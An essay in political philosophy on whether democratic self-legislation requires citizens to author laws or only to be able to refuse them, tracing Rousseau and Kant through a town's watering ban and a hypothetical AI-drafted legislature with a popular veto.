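# Democratic self-legislation: whether free citizens must author their laws or need only be able to refuse them

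## What it means to write a law, approve it or merely not refuse it

Democratic self-legislation means that the people who must obey the laws also make them together. The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the idea its classic form in 1762. Immanuel Kant reworked it in Prussia at the end of that century, and Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher and social theorist who died in 2026, rebuilt it for large modern states. All three were trying to explain how people can be free when they must obey the law, since officials fine or jail people who ignore laws but not people who ignore advice.

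Thinkers in the self-legislation tradition deny that people must trade some freedom for safety. In *The Social Contract*, Rousseau sought an association that protects every member with the force of all, and in which each member "may still obey himself alone, and remain as free as before." Kant defined political freedom as independence from being constrained by another person's choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*. On that definition, a limit on what I may do makes me unfree only if somebody else's choice sets it. So in this tradition, you are free under a law if the law is your own. The opposite condition, heteronomy, is being governed by a will other than one's own, even a wise and kind one.

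Nearly everything then depends on what "your own" means. People call a house their own if they built it, chose it from a catalogue, or inherited it and never sold it. A law could likewise be mine because I helped to write it, because I voted for it, or because I could have helped to stop it and did not. It could even be mine in the weaker sense that any reasonable person in my place would have accepted it. Each of these can be true without the others.

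### Five steps and a water rule

It helps to break lawmaking into steps. Take a small town whose reservoir runs low every August.

1. **Choosing what to legislate on.** Someone puts water on the agenda, and not parking or school meals. The power to put a proposed law on the agenda is called initiative.
2. **Drafting.** Someone writes the text: no watering of gardens between eight in the morning and eight in the evening, June to September, on pain of a fifty-euro fine.
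3. **Discussing and amending.** People argue about the draft and change it. Perhaps vegetable plots get an exemption.
4. **Deciding.** The town adopts the text or turns it down.
5. **Revising or repealing.** Two years later the town digs a new well, and someone asks whether the ban still makes sense.

Real lawmaking doesn't divide so neatly into steps. A draft may circulate before anyone has agreed that there is a problem, and the fifth step repeats the first with an old law as its topic. But the division is enough to distinguish three residents.

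Ana takes part in all five steps. At a spring meeting she persuades her neighbours to deal with the reservoir, then she helps draft the ban, argues for the vegetable plots, votes, and proposes repealing the ban after the new well opens. Ben receives a ballot with the finished text and boxes for yes and no. He would have preferred to charge heavy users more and leave everyone else alone, but the ballot doesn't offer that option. Carla receives a notice with the same text, which adds that the ban will take effect in thirty days unless enough residents object, and she puts it in a drawer.

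Of the three, only Ana has authorship, which means having a part in settling what a law says, and not only whether it takes effect. She would still have had that part if her neighbours rejected every word she suggested. Ben might open the envelope and find exactly the rule he would have written, but he would not be its author, and nothing in the procedure makes it likely that next year's ballot will please him as well. Rousseau similarly argued that a ruler's will may happen to agree with the will of the people on some point, but that it would be luck if the agreement lasted.

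Rousseau also distinguished the simple right of voting, which nobody can take from the citizens, from the rights of stating views, making proposals, and "dividing and discussing," which he said governments are always most careful to keep for their own members. ("Dividing" presumably means splitting a motion so that its parts go to separate votes, which would have let Ben accept the hours and refuse the fine.) He did not pursue the subject, saying it needed a treatise to itself, and much of the later argument about self-legislation is about the difference he left unexamined, between Ana's rights and Ben's.

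### Actual, tacit and possible consent

Ben and Carla do not write the law, but a defender of their town might say they consent to it. "Consent" can mean at least three different things.

Actual consent is agreement that a person gives by some act, such as ticking the yes box or raising a hand, so one can look up whether they gave it.

Tacit consent is consent inferred from the silence of people who were free to object, as in the case of Carla's thirty days. Rousseau held that the commands of rulers can pass for the general will (his term for the will of the citizens as members of one body, directed at their common interest) so long as the people are free to oppose them and do not. In such a case, he took "universal silence" to imply consent. Elsewhere he described the ruler who forbids assemblies, profits from "a silence he does not allow to be broken," and then claims the support of everyone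 who was too frightened to speak. Nobody objects in either a frightened town or a contented one, so to tell them apart one has to know what would have happened to a person who did object.

Rousseau put the same kind of limit on consent inferred from residence. He held that living in a state's territory counts as submitting to its sovereign only if the state is free, because elsewhere family, property, violence or having nowhere else to go may keep a man there against his will. It seems natural to add more ordinary obstacles to his list. If the notice went to Carla's old address, ran to four hundred pages, or reached her the day before the deadline, her silence is poor evidence of consent, even though nobody threatened her.

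A law meets Kant's test of possible consent if a whole people could agree to it, regardless of what anyone did or failed to do. The chapter *Kant on the General Will Test and the Categorical Imperative Procedure* (2025) treats this test as a formal procedure for telling legitimate draft laws from illegitimate ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kant's two examples. A law that grants hereditary privileges to one class fails, since it would be irrational for everyone outside the class to accept fewer privileges than its members have. A war tax that falls fairly on all can pass even if the citizens oppose the war, since the state may have good reasons for fighting that they do not know.

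Both examples have parallels in the town. Suppose the ban exempts the descendants of the founding families. The whole town could not agree to that, so the ban would fail Kant's test even if the founding families were a majority and passed it. A fair levy to repair the dam, by contrast, could pass the test even if every resident opposed it because they had not seen the engineer's report. So a law can have most people's actual consent but lack possible consent, or have possible consent without anyone's actual consent. The test also gives Ana, Ben and Carla no role. Whoever makes the law is bound in conscience to apply it, and Kant did not allow the people to reject a law for failing it.

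Hardly any law has the actual consent of everyone, and the tradition does not require it. For Rousseau, only the founding agreement must be unanimous, and after that the majority binds the rest. When people say that "the town" consented to the ban, they usually mean that enough residents did.

### Whom silence helps

A rule for passing laws must settle how many people have to approve or refuse a law, and how to count those who stay silent. Approval rules and objection rules count silence in opposite ways. Ben lives under an approval rule, so a proposed law takes effect only if enough people vote for it. Carla lives under an objection rule, so a proposed law takes effect unless enough people refuse it.

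Suppose the town has 1,000 voters, of whom 200 favour the watering ban, 300 oppose it, and 500 say nothing because they are busy with other things. Both rules set the same threshold of more than half of all voters. Under the approval rule, the ban needs 501 votes in favour and gets 200, so it fails. Under the objection rule, opponents need 501 refusals to block the ban and have 300, so it takes force. The same opinions lead to different laws under the two rules, and under the objection rule the town gets a law with more opponents than supporters.

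Let *Y* be the number who say yes, *N* the number who say no and *S* the number who stay silent, so that *Y* + *N* + *S* is the whole electorate. Under the approval rule, a law passes when *Y* is more than half of the electorate. Under the objection rule, it passes unless *N* is more than half, which means that it passes when *Y* + *S* is at least half. The objection rule therefore counts silence as support for the law.

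- Any law that passes under the approval rule would also pass under the objection rule. The converse is false.
- If nobody is silent, the two rules agree on everything except an exact tie.
- If neither camp reaches a majority of the whole electorate, the rules always disagree. At the extreme, with 500 against and 500 silent, a law with no supporters at all takes effect under the objection rule.

A town could soften this by counting only the votes people cast. If 300 people voted against the ban and 200 for it, the ban would then lose under either rule. But under an objection rule there is usually no ballot until somebody demands one, so the same problem arises earlier. If forcing a vote takes 400 signatures, the 300 opponents are too few to get one. The burden of finding out about the law, organising and turning up falls on those who want to stop it, whereas under an approval rule it falls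 on those who want to pass it.

There are sensible reasons for the objection rule. Most people do not want to vote on minor matters such as garden hoses. If a town has many of these to settle, and most proposals are harmless, requiring a positive majority each time may mean that nothing gets settled. The case for counting silence as agreement is strongest where the stakes are low and objecting is easy, and it weakens as the stakes rise or objecting gets harder.

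The town's decision also depends on the reversion, the policy that applies if a proposal is refused. Here that is unlimited watering, which leaves the reservoir empty in August. Someone who dislikes the ban may dislike an empty reservoir more, so a proposer who knows this may be able to pass a ban that voters dislike.

### Handing over the first three steps

Suppose the town gives steps one to three to AI systems. Software tracks the reservoir and selects water as this year's topic. It generates a text, compares it with alternatives, revises it and publishes a final version. The residents' only power is to refuse that version. A state that did the same with tax, policing and schools would test the tradition, because AI systems would propose and write its laws and the people would keep a veto.

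The residents of such a place have a veto-only role, meaning they can stop a proposed law but cannot propose or amend one. Ben and Carla already had this role, with human drafters. Their town used different rules for the fourth step, and an AI-run legislature could use either. People can refuse a law under an approval rule by withholding their yes, but under an objection rule they have to act. The objection rule requires less of them, and its results are harder to call self-legislation.

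In both versions the AI systems are the agenda-setter, meaning that they alone decide which proposals are put to a vote and what those proposals say. The residents may discuss the draft in cafés and newspapers for as long as they like, but the procedure gives them no way to change the text. If they could tell the systems which problems to take up, or send a draft back with changes, they would have a part in the first or third step, and their role would no longer be veto-only.

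The fifth step needs some care, because repealing an old law requires proposing that it end. People who cannot propose therefore cannot repeal, and a ban that Carla let through in a month when she was distracted stays in force until the AI systems put its repeal on the agenda. This matters for the argument from silence. Rousseau held that a people continually confirms the old laws it "does not abrogate as it might," which assumes that the people could abrogate them at any time. The arrangement could include a standing power of repeal, but that would be a considerable addition to the veto.

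The people also hold this veto collectively, so Carla cannot refuse a law unless 500 others join her. A veto for every individual would require unanimity, and it is hard to think of a rule that would survive that in a town of 1,000. Philip Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, describes a different power, which he calls editorial. It lets individuals or groups challenge a law before an impartial body, which may then amend it or throw it out.

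Philosophers can disagree about whether people with only a veto still make their own laws because the tradition calls the people the author of the law but gives much of an author's work to others. Rousseau let an outsider draft the laws, Kant accepted a lawmaker who never consults anyone, and Habermas has citizens shape the law mostly indirectly, through public discussion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes. Republicans such as Pettit give independent weight to the power to contest and reject laws, which leaves open how much a people's freedom ever depended on writing them.

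## Rousseau: the people ratifies laws that others may draft

Rousseau wrote *The Social Contract* to set out principles of right, and he left few instructions for running an assembly. A reader can still work out most of a procedure from the book, including who votes, on what kind of text, what question the voters answer, how often they must meet, and what their silence means. The book leaves unclear who may propose a law, and two political scientists have reached opposite conclusions from the same chapters. The answer determines whether Ben, with his finished text and two boxes, lacks something that Rousseau thought free citizens must have or already has nearly everything they need.

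### Obeying a law that we prescribe to ourselves

Rousseau asked how people can pool their strength for protection while each still obeys only himself. His solution in Book I is for each person to hand himself and all his rights over to the whole community. He thought this was safe because everyone hands over the same things, so nobody gains by making the terms harsh, and each member acquires over every other the same right that he gives up over himself. He concluded that a person who gives himself to all "gives himself to nobody."

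After the agreement, everyone is both a citizen, who shares in the power to make laws, and a subject, who lives under them. Rousseau called the people in its lawmaking role the Sovereign and distinguished it from the government, by which he meant only the officers who carry out the laws. On this account, people obey themselves so long as the Sovereign and the subjects are the same people.

Rousseau then argued that a person who enters the social contract loses natural liberty, an unlimited right to whatever one can get, and gains secure property and civil liberty, which the general will limits. To these gains he added moral liberty, writing that "obedience to a law which we prescribe to ourselves is liberty," whereas following mere appetite is slavery. He stopped there, remarking that he had already said too much and that the philosophical meaning of the word "liberty" did not concern him.

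The definition does not settle how much of a law's text a person must have written. A man prescribes himself a diet whether he works one out or finds one in a book, thinks it over and resolves to keep it. Rousseau was contrasting adopting a rule with merely following an appetite, and Ben adopts a rule when he votes yes. It is less clear whether he adopts it when he votes no and loses.

### A rule from everyone, for everyone

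In Book II, Rousseau defined law before asking who should write it. He held that a law exists when the whole people makes a rule for the whole people, so a law cannot single anyone out. A law may create privileges but may not grant one to a person by name, and it may set up a hereditary monarchy but may not choose the king. In the town with the failing reservoir, a ban on watering gardens by day can be a law because it covers every garden. A fine on one named household could not be a law even if all 1,000 voters approved it. Rousseau called such an act a decree and assigned decrees to the government.

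Rousseau expected this generality to produce fairness through each voter's self-interest. People who vote on a general rule are voting on how it will treat them, so each thinks of himself while he votes for all. That is why the general will must "both come from all and apply to all." This does not depend on who drafted the text, since Ben will live under the ban and has as much reason as Ana to weigh its burdens. A drafter from outside the town has no such reason, because he will never pay the fine. If a foreign sage or an AI system writes the rule, then on Rousseau's account only the voters have interests of their own that push them to be fair.

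From this definition Rousseau concluded that "the people, being subject to the laws, ought to be their author," a sentence the later tradition took up. He added that only those who come together to form a society should regulate its conditions. Read without the rest of the book, this passage seems to give the people everything that Ana gives them.

In Book III, though, Rousseau stated the people's power in its strictest form, and there he used a different verb, *ratify*. Arguing against parliaments, he claimed that a will cannot be represented, because another person's will is either the same as mine or different from it. A people's deputies are therefore only its stewards. They can settle nothing for good, and a law that the people has not ratified in person is void. The English, he thought, are free only while they are electing members of parliament, and slaves afterwards. But a people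 can ratify only a text that someone has already written. Rousseau objected to members of parliament having the final say on laws, and he raised no objection there to their drafting them.

### What the voters have to judge

Rousseau's idea of the general will makes Ben's position look more respectable than one might expect. Rousseau distinguished the general will from the "will of all," which is only the sum of what people privately want. Suppose everyone in the town wants the reservoir to last until autumn, but gardeners also want longer watering hours and people without gardens want no watering at all. Rousseau thought that if these extra wishes cancel out, what is left is the common interest. He claimed that a well-informed people would always arrive at it if its members did not communicate with one another before deciding. Parties prevent this. If 600 gardeners form a club and vote as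 a block, nothing balances their extra wish, and the town gets a law that favors gardeners.

People who write their own laws would presumably have to discuss them at length. But Rousseau wanted each citizen to think "only his own thoughts," and in Book IV he treated long debates as a sign that private interests were gaining influence. A citizen who reads a finished text alone and judges it is fairly close to the voter he had in mind.

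Rousseau held in Book IV that citizens voting on a law should ask whether it conforms to the general will, not whether they like it. The count of votes gives the answer. On this view, a citizen who votes no and loses was mistaken about the general will. If his side had won, he would have got something that, as a citizen, he did not want, and he would have been unfree. Rousseau admitted that this assumes a majority that still cares about the common interest. Without one, he said, nobody is free whichever way he votes. He wanted near-unanimity on grave questions and accepted narrow majorities on urgent ones.

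Many readers have found this hard to believe, and it is convenient for majorities. A less familiar weakness is that voters can use Rousseau's question to reject a bad proposal but not to choose between two acceptable ones. Ben would rather charge heavy users than ban daytime watering, but both rules might serve the common interest. In that case an honest voter should say yes to either, and the town will adopt whichever is proposed first, so the choice falls to whoever makes the proposals.

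Whether a drafter could know the answer before the vote depends on whether the majority's verdict is evidence of the answer or determines it. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 voters more than 99.9 per cent. Several theorists have used the theorem to explain why Rousseau thought the general will is always right. On their reading, the vote is very good evidence of an answer that was already true, and a clever enough drafter could have known it too.

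*Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* rejects this use of the theorem. It argues that Rousseau took the majority's opinion to constitute the content of the general will, so there is no independent standard by which the majority could be right or wrong. A drafter could then only guess at the general will, because there would be nothing to know until the people voted. This reading fits Rousseau's insistence on counting votes, but it fits less well with his remark in Book II that the people "is often deceived." It is hard to see what a people could be deceived about if its verdict makes the answer true. Treating the vote as evidence of the general will seems to me to handle that remark better, though it makes the vote look replaceable in principle. Rousseau responds to this worry in his account of the person who drafts the laws.

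### The stranger who drafts

Rousseau said that the people ought to be the author of its laws, but he immediately doubted that it could write them. He asked how a "blind multitude," which often does not know what it wants because it rarely knows what is good for it, could carry out something as difficult as creating a system of laws. He thought the people always wants its own good but does not always see it, so he introduced a figure he called the Legislator.

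Rousseau's ideal lawgiver would be a superior intelligence who sees all human passions but feels none, who has no kinship with our nature but knows it thoroughly, and whose happiness does not depend on ours although he is willing to look after it. He would work in one century and enjoy the results in the next. Rousseau concluded that "it would take gods to give men laws," but then described how human beings had done it. Greek towns commonly asked foreigners to draw up their laws, and Geneva had benefited from the same custom. Lycurgus gave up the throne before he began giving Sparta its laws.

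Rousseau holds that anyone who commands people should not also command the laws, or he will write his passions into them, which is why Lycurgus resigned his throne. The Legislator therefore holds no office in the state he founds. He is neither a magistrate nor the Sovereign, and he has no right to enact the laws he drafts. The people could not give him that right even if it wanted to, because only the general will can bind individuals. A drafter who claims to know the general will in advance may be right, but nobody can be sure until the people has voted freely.

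Rousseau's example was the decemvirs, the ten men whom Rome appointed in the fifth century BC to write down its laws. He has them tell the people, "Nothing we propose to you can pass into law without your consent," and then urge them to be themselves authors of "the laws which are to make you happy." The Romans consent to a text that ten other men wrote, and Rousseau lets the decemvirs call them its authors. This is the closest he comes in the book to equating authorship with approval. In the Roman historian Livy's fuller account, the decemvirs posted their draft, asked the citizens to discuss each article and report what was excessive or missing, and corrected the text before the vote. Rousseau left out the citizens' share in amendment, the third step of lawmaking.

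The people's consent is also odd because the Legislator must win it without force or argument. He has no power to compel them, and they would not follow his reasons, since a nation would need to have lived under good laws already to appreciate the reasons for them. He must therefore persuade "without convincing," and Rousseau noted that founders have usually done so by attributing their laws to the gods. One can fairly ask how free a vote is when the voters do not understand the reasons for the laws and hold a false belief about their source. Rousseau's defence was that anyone can bribe an oracle or train a bird to whisper in his ear, but only a wise founder's laws survive him. Survival may be a good test of the laws, but it does little to show that the people who first voted for them did so freely.

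He also limited when drafters may propose laws. Usurpers, he observed, bring about or choose times of trouble so that they can use public fear to pass laws that the people would never adopt when calm. He thought the timing of a law was one of the surest ways to tell a legislator from a tyrant.

Rousseau's Legislator cannot be a model for everyday lawmaking, because he founds a state and then has no further role in it. AI systems that drafted a town's laws every year would have a permanent place in its constitution, which Rousseau denied the Legislator. A state still needs new laws, such as a watering ban, forty years after its founding, and Rousseau does not say in his chapter on the Legislator who drafts them.

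### When silence counts

Defenders of a veto can cite Rousseau's remark in Book II that unopposed commands may pass for the general will, but the remark follows his argument that a people cannot give its sovereignty away. He holds that a people can say it now wants what a certain man wants, but not that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow, because a will cannot bind itself for the future and a people that simply promises to obey stops being a people.

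So a people can accept particular commands by staying silent, but it cannot accept all future commands in advance. An objection rule is hard to classify because it can resemble either kind of acceptance. Carla's town might have adopted its thirty-day rule by a vote years ago. If objecting is easy and residents sometimes do it, each month of silence looks like a fresh decision. But if objecting is so difficult that nobody has managed it, the old vote looks more like a promise to obey.

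The remark about silence also conflicts with Book III, where Rousseau required the people to ratify every law in person and held that the Sovereign can act only when the people has assembled. Carla, at home with a notice in her drawer, is not in an assembly. One way to reconcile the two is to read the remark as covering the government's day-to-day orders, with formal laws still needing a vote. This reading removes the contradiction, but it does not fit easily with his phrase about commands passing for "general wills."

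Rousseau's other remark on silence, that the people confirms old laws by not repealing them, supports the objection rule even less. Silence there only continues a will the people has already declared, and nothing in the passage lets a new law come into force because nobody spoke. Rousseau thought old laws deserve respect because the people would have revoked them "a thousand times" if they were bad, but in a town where only the drafters can propose a repeal, a law's age is no evidence of its quality.

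Rousseau gives the veto its strongest support in a passage of Book I that does not mention silence. Attacking the idea that a people could sell itself to a king, he wrote that an arbitrary government would be legitimate only if every generation were able to accept or reject it, but that it would then no longer be arbitrary. Here a standing power to refuse changes the kind of rule people live under, even though they have written none of it. But he was writing about accepting a whole government, and a people may be content to keep its government while objecting to many of the laws.

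### Meetings that nobody can cancel

Rousseau wanted the people to hold regular assemblies, besides any emergency meetings, so that their freedom to object would not depend on the goodwill of officials. The law fixes the dates, so the people gather without anyone having to call them, and no official may cancel or postpone the assemblies. The stronger the government, the more often they should take place. While the people are assembled, the government's authority lapses, and the humblest citizen's person is as sacred as that of the highest magistrate.

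Rousseau says each of these assemblies should open with two separate votes, one on whether to keep the present form of government and one on whether to leave the administration with the people who now run it. Both are yes-or-no questions. Neither the citizens nor the officials choose the wording, and nobody may keep the questions off the agenda. Rousseau also held that the people can revoke any fundamental law, even the social compact. The residents of a town with only a veto have neither these guaranteed votes nor the power to revoke laws, so they can never put the drafters' own position to a vote.

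The fixed dates are his remedy for rulers who silence the people and then claim that silence as support. His example was again the decemvirs, who had told the Romans to be the authors of their own laws, but who stayed in office for a second year and tried to make their power permanent by forbidding the people to assemble. He believed that every government, once armed with public force, sooner or later does the same. Regular meetings cannot prevent this, but they expose it, because a ruler who blocks an assembly that the law has already called must openly declare himself a lawbreaker.

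Fear can corrupt votes as well as silence. In Book IV Rousseau noted that a people votes unanimously both when it is healthy and when it has fallen into servitude, because in servitude fear and flattery turn votes into acclamation. Critics later said much the same of Napoleon Bonaparte's plebiscites.

In one respect, these rules favour the magistrates. Apart from the assemblies on fixed dates, an assembly is lawful only if the magistrates summon it in the prescribed form. For Rousseau, anything decided at another meeting is void, including a water rule passed by citizens who gather on their own.

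### An office that can only prevent

Rousseau described an institution that has only a veto, and he kept it distinct from the people. In Book IV he recommended that some states set up a tribunate to guard the laws and keep the Sovereign and the government in balance. The tribunes of Rome protected the people against its rulers, and the ephors of Sparta held both in check. Rousseau thought such a body should have no share in legislative or executive power, and that this made it stronger, because "while it can do nothing, it can prevent anything from being done." He warned that with slightly too much power it overturns the state, and he suggested that it should not sit permanently.

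If the power to block is no share in legislative power, then a people that can only block seems to have no legislative power either. This would be a serious objection to calling Ben or Carla a lawmaker, but it works much better against Carla. Under an approval rule, no law exists until the people says yes, so Ben's vote, together with the others, turns a piece of writing into a law. Carla's silence adds nothing to the text, and her part looks very like that of a tribune who stays quiet while a measure goes ahead on the authority of whoever passed it.

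### Who may propose: the Geneva writings

*The Social Contract* comes closest to describing an ordinary proposal in a country scene in Book IV. Rousseau pictured a people with a single will for its common good, simple laws, and citizens whom clever speakers cannot easily fool. Such a state needs few new laws, and everyone sees when one is necessary. The first man to propose it only says aloud what the others have already felt. He could seemingly be any citizen, since anyone else would have proposed the same thing. The chapter ends with a critical remark about governments that keep the rights of proposing and discussing to themselves, but Rousseau never says that they are wrong to do it.

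Rousseau had been much plainer seven years earlier, in 1755, when he dedicated his *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality*, often called the Second Discourse, to the Republic of Geneva and described the country in which he would have chosen to be born. All its citizens would share the right to legislate, but only the magistrates could propose new laws. This would guard against self-interested schemes and the kind of innovation that in his view had ruined Athens. The magistrates would use their right cautiously, and the people would be slow to consent. His ideal citizens had exactly Ben's role, and he praised them for being content to sanction the laws and to decide major public questions on the motion of their rulers.

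Dedications flatter, and Geneva's magistrates were among the readers of Rousseau's. By 1764 he had reason to see them differently. Two years earlier the Small Council, the body of magistrates that ran the city, had condemned *The Social Contract* and *Emile*, his book on education. When some citizens protested, the Small Council refused to put their complaints to the General Council, the assembly of the city's citizens, claiming a "negative right" to decide what the assembly would hear. Rousseau replied in *Letters Written from the Mountain*, where he described the Genevans as sovereign for a few hours a year and subjects the rest of the time.

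Yet he did not demand that every citizen be able to put a bill to the assembly. He was willing to let the Council reject proposals for new laws, but not complaints that the government was breaking existing ones, because the government would then be judging accusations against itself. Legislative power, he argued, includes maintaining the laws as well as making them. The citizens still exist between assemblies, though scattered, and can watch how officials apply the law. Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought, calls such a people a sleeping sovereign. Over these years Rousseau became far more suspicious of the magistrates, but he still thought they could filter new laws.

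### Gatekeepers or framers

In *Rousseau on Agenda-Setting and Majority Rule*, Putterman (2003) accepted that Rousseau gives representatives the authority to initiate laws, but denied that this harms the people's sovereignty or makes its self-rule feeble. He was responding to readers who think Rousseau quietly handed power to an elected elite, which settles the agenda beforehand and leaves a passive majority to vote on it. Putterman argued that experts can propose laws without reducing citizens to applauding them, if the constitution is well balanced and participation strengthens the habit of participating.

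Scott (2005), in *Rousseau's Anti–Agenda-Setting Agenda and Contemporary Democratic Theory*, took Putterman to be saying that the people delegates an *exclusive* power of initiative to the executive, and held that Rousseau's people delegates no such power. On Scott's reading, Putterman's solution to the problem of self-legislation was what Rousseau saw as the greatest danger to it.

Scott also considered the problem that remains if nobody controls the agenda. Suppose the town has three equal groups and three options: the ban, a charge on heavy users, and doing nothing. The first group prefers them in that order. The second prefers the charge, then nothing, then the ban, and the third prefers nothing, then the ban, then the charge. Two groups out of three prefer the ban to the charge, two prefer the charge to nothing, and two prefer nothing to the ban. Every option therefore loses to another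 by majority vote, and whoever sets the agenda can determine which one wins. Scott argued that Rousseau had anticipated this difficulty and addressed it. Rousseau could appeal to his demand that voters judge what the common interest requires instead of ranking what they would like. That might make such cycles rarer, though they can also arise when people disagree about the common interest.

In his reply, *Rousseau on the People as Legislative Gatekeepers, Not Framers*, Putterman (2005) disputed the view, which he attributed to Scott, that the people alone drafts the laws. He argued that Rousseau's scattered statements establish only a right of the people to take part in agenda-setting *by others*. On this reading, citizens are gatekeepers who legislate for themselves by controlling which drafts become law.

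Scott's reading is hard to reconcile with the decemvirs, the word "ratified," and the rule that voids most assemblies the magistrates did not call. The dedication of 1755 contradicts it outright, if the dedication counts as part of Rousseau's theory. A defender can answer that the decemvirs and the Legislator belong to the founding of a state, and that the Geneva writings concern one city's constitution. This answer has some force, but it leaves Rousseau without any account of how a "blind multitude" would draft its own ordinary laws, and he readily described procedures he cared about.

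Rousseau's distrust of government is a problem for Putterman's reading. Rousseau held that every government works constantly against the Sovereign and must sooner or later overpower it. Officials form a body with a will of its own, and in a perfect act of legislation that will should count for very little. He warned that a state falls into despotism or anarchy if the magistrate wants to give laws. It would be strange for him to give control of the agenda to the body whose influence on lawmaking he most wanted to limit. Putterman can reply that proposing laws is not the same as giving them, and that the fixed assemblies exist to keep the proposers in check. But Rousseau's two guaranteed questions let the people dismiss its officials without letting it bring up a law that they would rather not discuss.

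Rousseau's texts do not settle whether magistrates may propose laws, though on balance they suggest he could accept it. They give much less support to giving magistrates alone this power permanently, with no way for citizens to influence what comes before them. Putterman's gatekeepers have a right to help set the agenda, which Ben and Carla lack.

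## Kant: laws to which a whole people could consent

Kant kept Rousseau's idea that law must come from the general will, but he did not think a people had to assemble to find out what it wills. A lawmaker could work it out alone by asking whether a whole people could agree to a proposed law. That makes self-legislation possible in a state where nobody votes, such as Kant's Prussia, but it leaves unclear what the people contribute to making the law.

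### Legislating alone, for everyone

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argued that people are morally free when they obey a law that their own reason gives them, which he called autonomy. A will that takes its law from elsewhere, even from a wish to be happy, is heteronomous. Someone tempted to make a promise he means to break should ask whether he could will that everybody did the same. He legislates for all rational beings, as they do for him, but he can do so without consulting them.

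Kant borrowed this picture from politics. Møller (2025), in *Kant and Fichte on Freedom and Citizens’ Assent*, follows Pauline Kleingeld in tracing Kant's first account of moral autonomy as self-legislation to a student's notes on his 1784 lectures on natural law. In his political writings, Kant then replaced Rousseau's assembly with a weaker version of the moral test.

Kant, though, thought law differs from morality in more than its use of force. A man who pays his taxes only because he fears prison has fully complied with the law, whereas morality also concerns his motive. Citizens therefore need not endorse the laws they obey, and Kant needs another explanation of how those laws are theirs.

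### Why only a united will can make law

Kant gave his explanation in section 46 of the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Since all rights come from the legislative authority, that authority must be unable to wrong anyone by its laws. A person can always wrong someone else by deciding for him, but cannot wrong himself by what he decides for himself, since, by an old legal maxim, no injury is done to a person who consents. So the authority to legislate can belong only to the united will of the people, in which "each decides the same thing for all and all for each."

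Kant argued in *Theory and Practice* (1793) that no individual will can legislate for a commonwealth, because a law that one person made for others would need a further law to limit the person who made it.

The maxim concerns one person's decisions about himself, so it is harder to apply to a thousand people. Although I cannot wrong myself by giving away my bicycle, I can wrong you by voting to give away yours. Kant's argument carries over to a people only if every member is among those who decide. If 501 residents vote for the watering ban and 499 vote against it, the majority seems to have decided for the minority.

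The same section gives the citizen a lawful freedom to obey only laws to which he has consented. Two years earlier, in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant had defined freedom as obeying only laws to which a person *could have* consented. Readers still disagree about which definition he meant.

Kant also restricted who counts as a full citizen. Voters had to be adult men who were their own masters, which meant supporting themselves without placing their labour at another's disposal. Kant illustrated the rule with a wig-maker, who sells a product and may vote, and a barber, who only provides a service and may not. He admitted in a footnote that the line was hard to draw. Large and small landowners each got one vote. Kant called those without a vote "passive" citizens, and held that the laws must respect their freedom and equality and let them work their way up to active status.

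Kant excluded women from voting on grounds he called natural but did not explain, so even Ana would have had no vote in his state. Most people who obeyed its laws would never have consented to them by any act. Either they were all unfree by his own definition, or a law can belong to people who had no part in passing it. Kant evidently believed the latter, and his test of possible consent is supposed to show how it can be true.

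### How the test works

Kant held that the original contract, by which a people forms a state, never took place and did not need to. It is an idea of reason that obliges every legislator to make only laws that the united will of a whole people could have produced. Subjects therefore have a duty to consider a law just if a whole people could consent to it, even if the people "would probably refuse its consent if it were consulted."

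Hereditary privilege fails Kant's test. The German jurist Justus Möser objected at the time, pointing out that many peoples had put up with a nobility. According to Gregory (2023), in *Does the Kantian state dominate?*, Kant replied that the contract concerns what people ought to agree to, not what they will accept.

Kant rejects a hereditary nobility because being born is not something a person does, so no one can gain or lose legal standing by it. Children may inherit money, even if this makes some families far richer than others over generations, but not a legal power to keep everyone else down. "Could not possibly agree" therefore means something like "could not agree while regarding themselves as equals under the law." Even a unanimous vote for a nobility would not count as agreement in this sense.

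According to Kant, a whole people could consent to a war tax that falls proportionately on all subjects, even if they think the war is pointless, because they have no right to judge whether it is necessary. But if the state taxed some landowners heavily and exempted others of the same class, the people could never agree to the tax, whatever they thought of the war, and could protest against it because it treats equals unequally.

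His third example is a law that fixes a church's doctrines for ever. It fails the test even if everyone alive wants it, because a people may not stop its descendants from correcting its mistakes. A watering ban that no later generation could repeal would presumably fail for the same reason, even if its hours were sensible.

Kant called the test of whether a whole people could consent to a law an infallible standard. He thought a ruler might be wrong about whether a tax was prudent, but not about whether it was just. *Kant on the General Will Test and the Categorical Imperative Procedure* argues that the test is far too vague to be infallible. A law giving men privileges over women could meet its formal requirements, and since Kant offered no account of which goods people need, the test cannot explain why censorship is worse than closing the shops on Sundays. One could reply that privileges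 for men also depend on birth, so Kant failed to apply his own reasoning. But if Kant could misapply the test to half the population, others could misapply it too, so it is not infallible.

The test does exclude paternalistic laws. Kant held that a government that treats its subjects as children, and decides for them how they ought to be happy, is the greatest despotism imaginable, even if it is kind. A ruler may restrict imports to keep the state strong enough to survive, since the state secures everyone's rights, but he may not make people happy against their will.

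### A ruler nobody elected

Kant distinguished who holds power in a state from how they use it. He called a government republican if those who make the laws are not those who carry them out. By this definition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a single monarch can legislate for a republic so long as ministers enforce the laws. In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), Kant added that autocrats have a duty to govern in a republican way, treating the people according to laws that a people of mature understanding would prescribe for itself, but do not have to ask the people for their consent.

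If the autocrat gets this wrong, the people may not resist. Kant argued that neither the ruler nor the people can judge their own case, so a right to resist would require another head of state to judge between them, and then another above that one. Subjects keep "freedom of the pen," the right to publish criticism of the laws. Kant defended it on the assumption that the ruler means well but may be ignorant or mistaken, and so can learn things from criticism that he would want to know. Of the five steps of lawmaking, subjects take some part in discussion, but they cannot amend the text or vote on it at the end. They have less power than Ben, who can withhold his consent.

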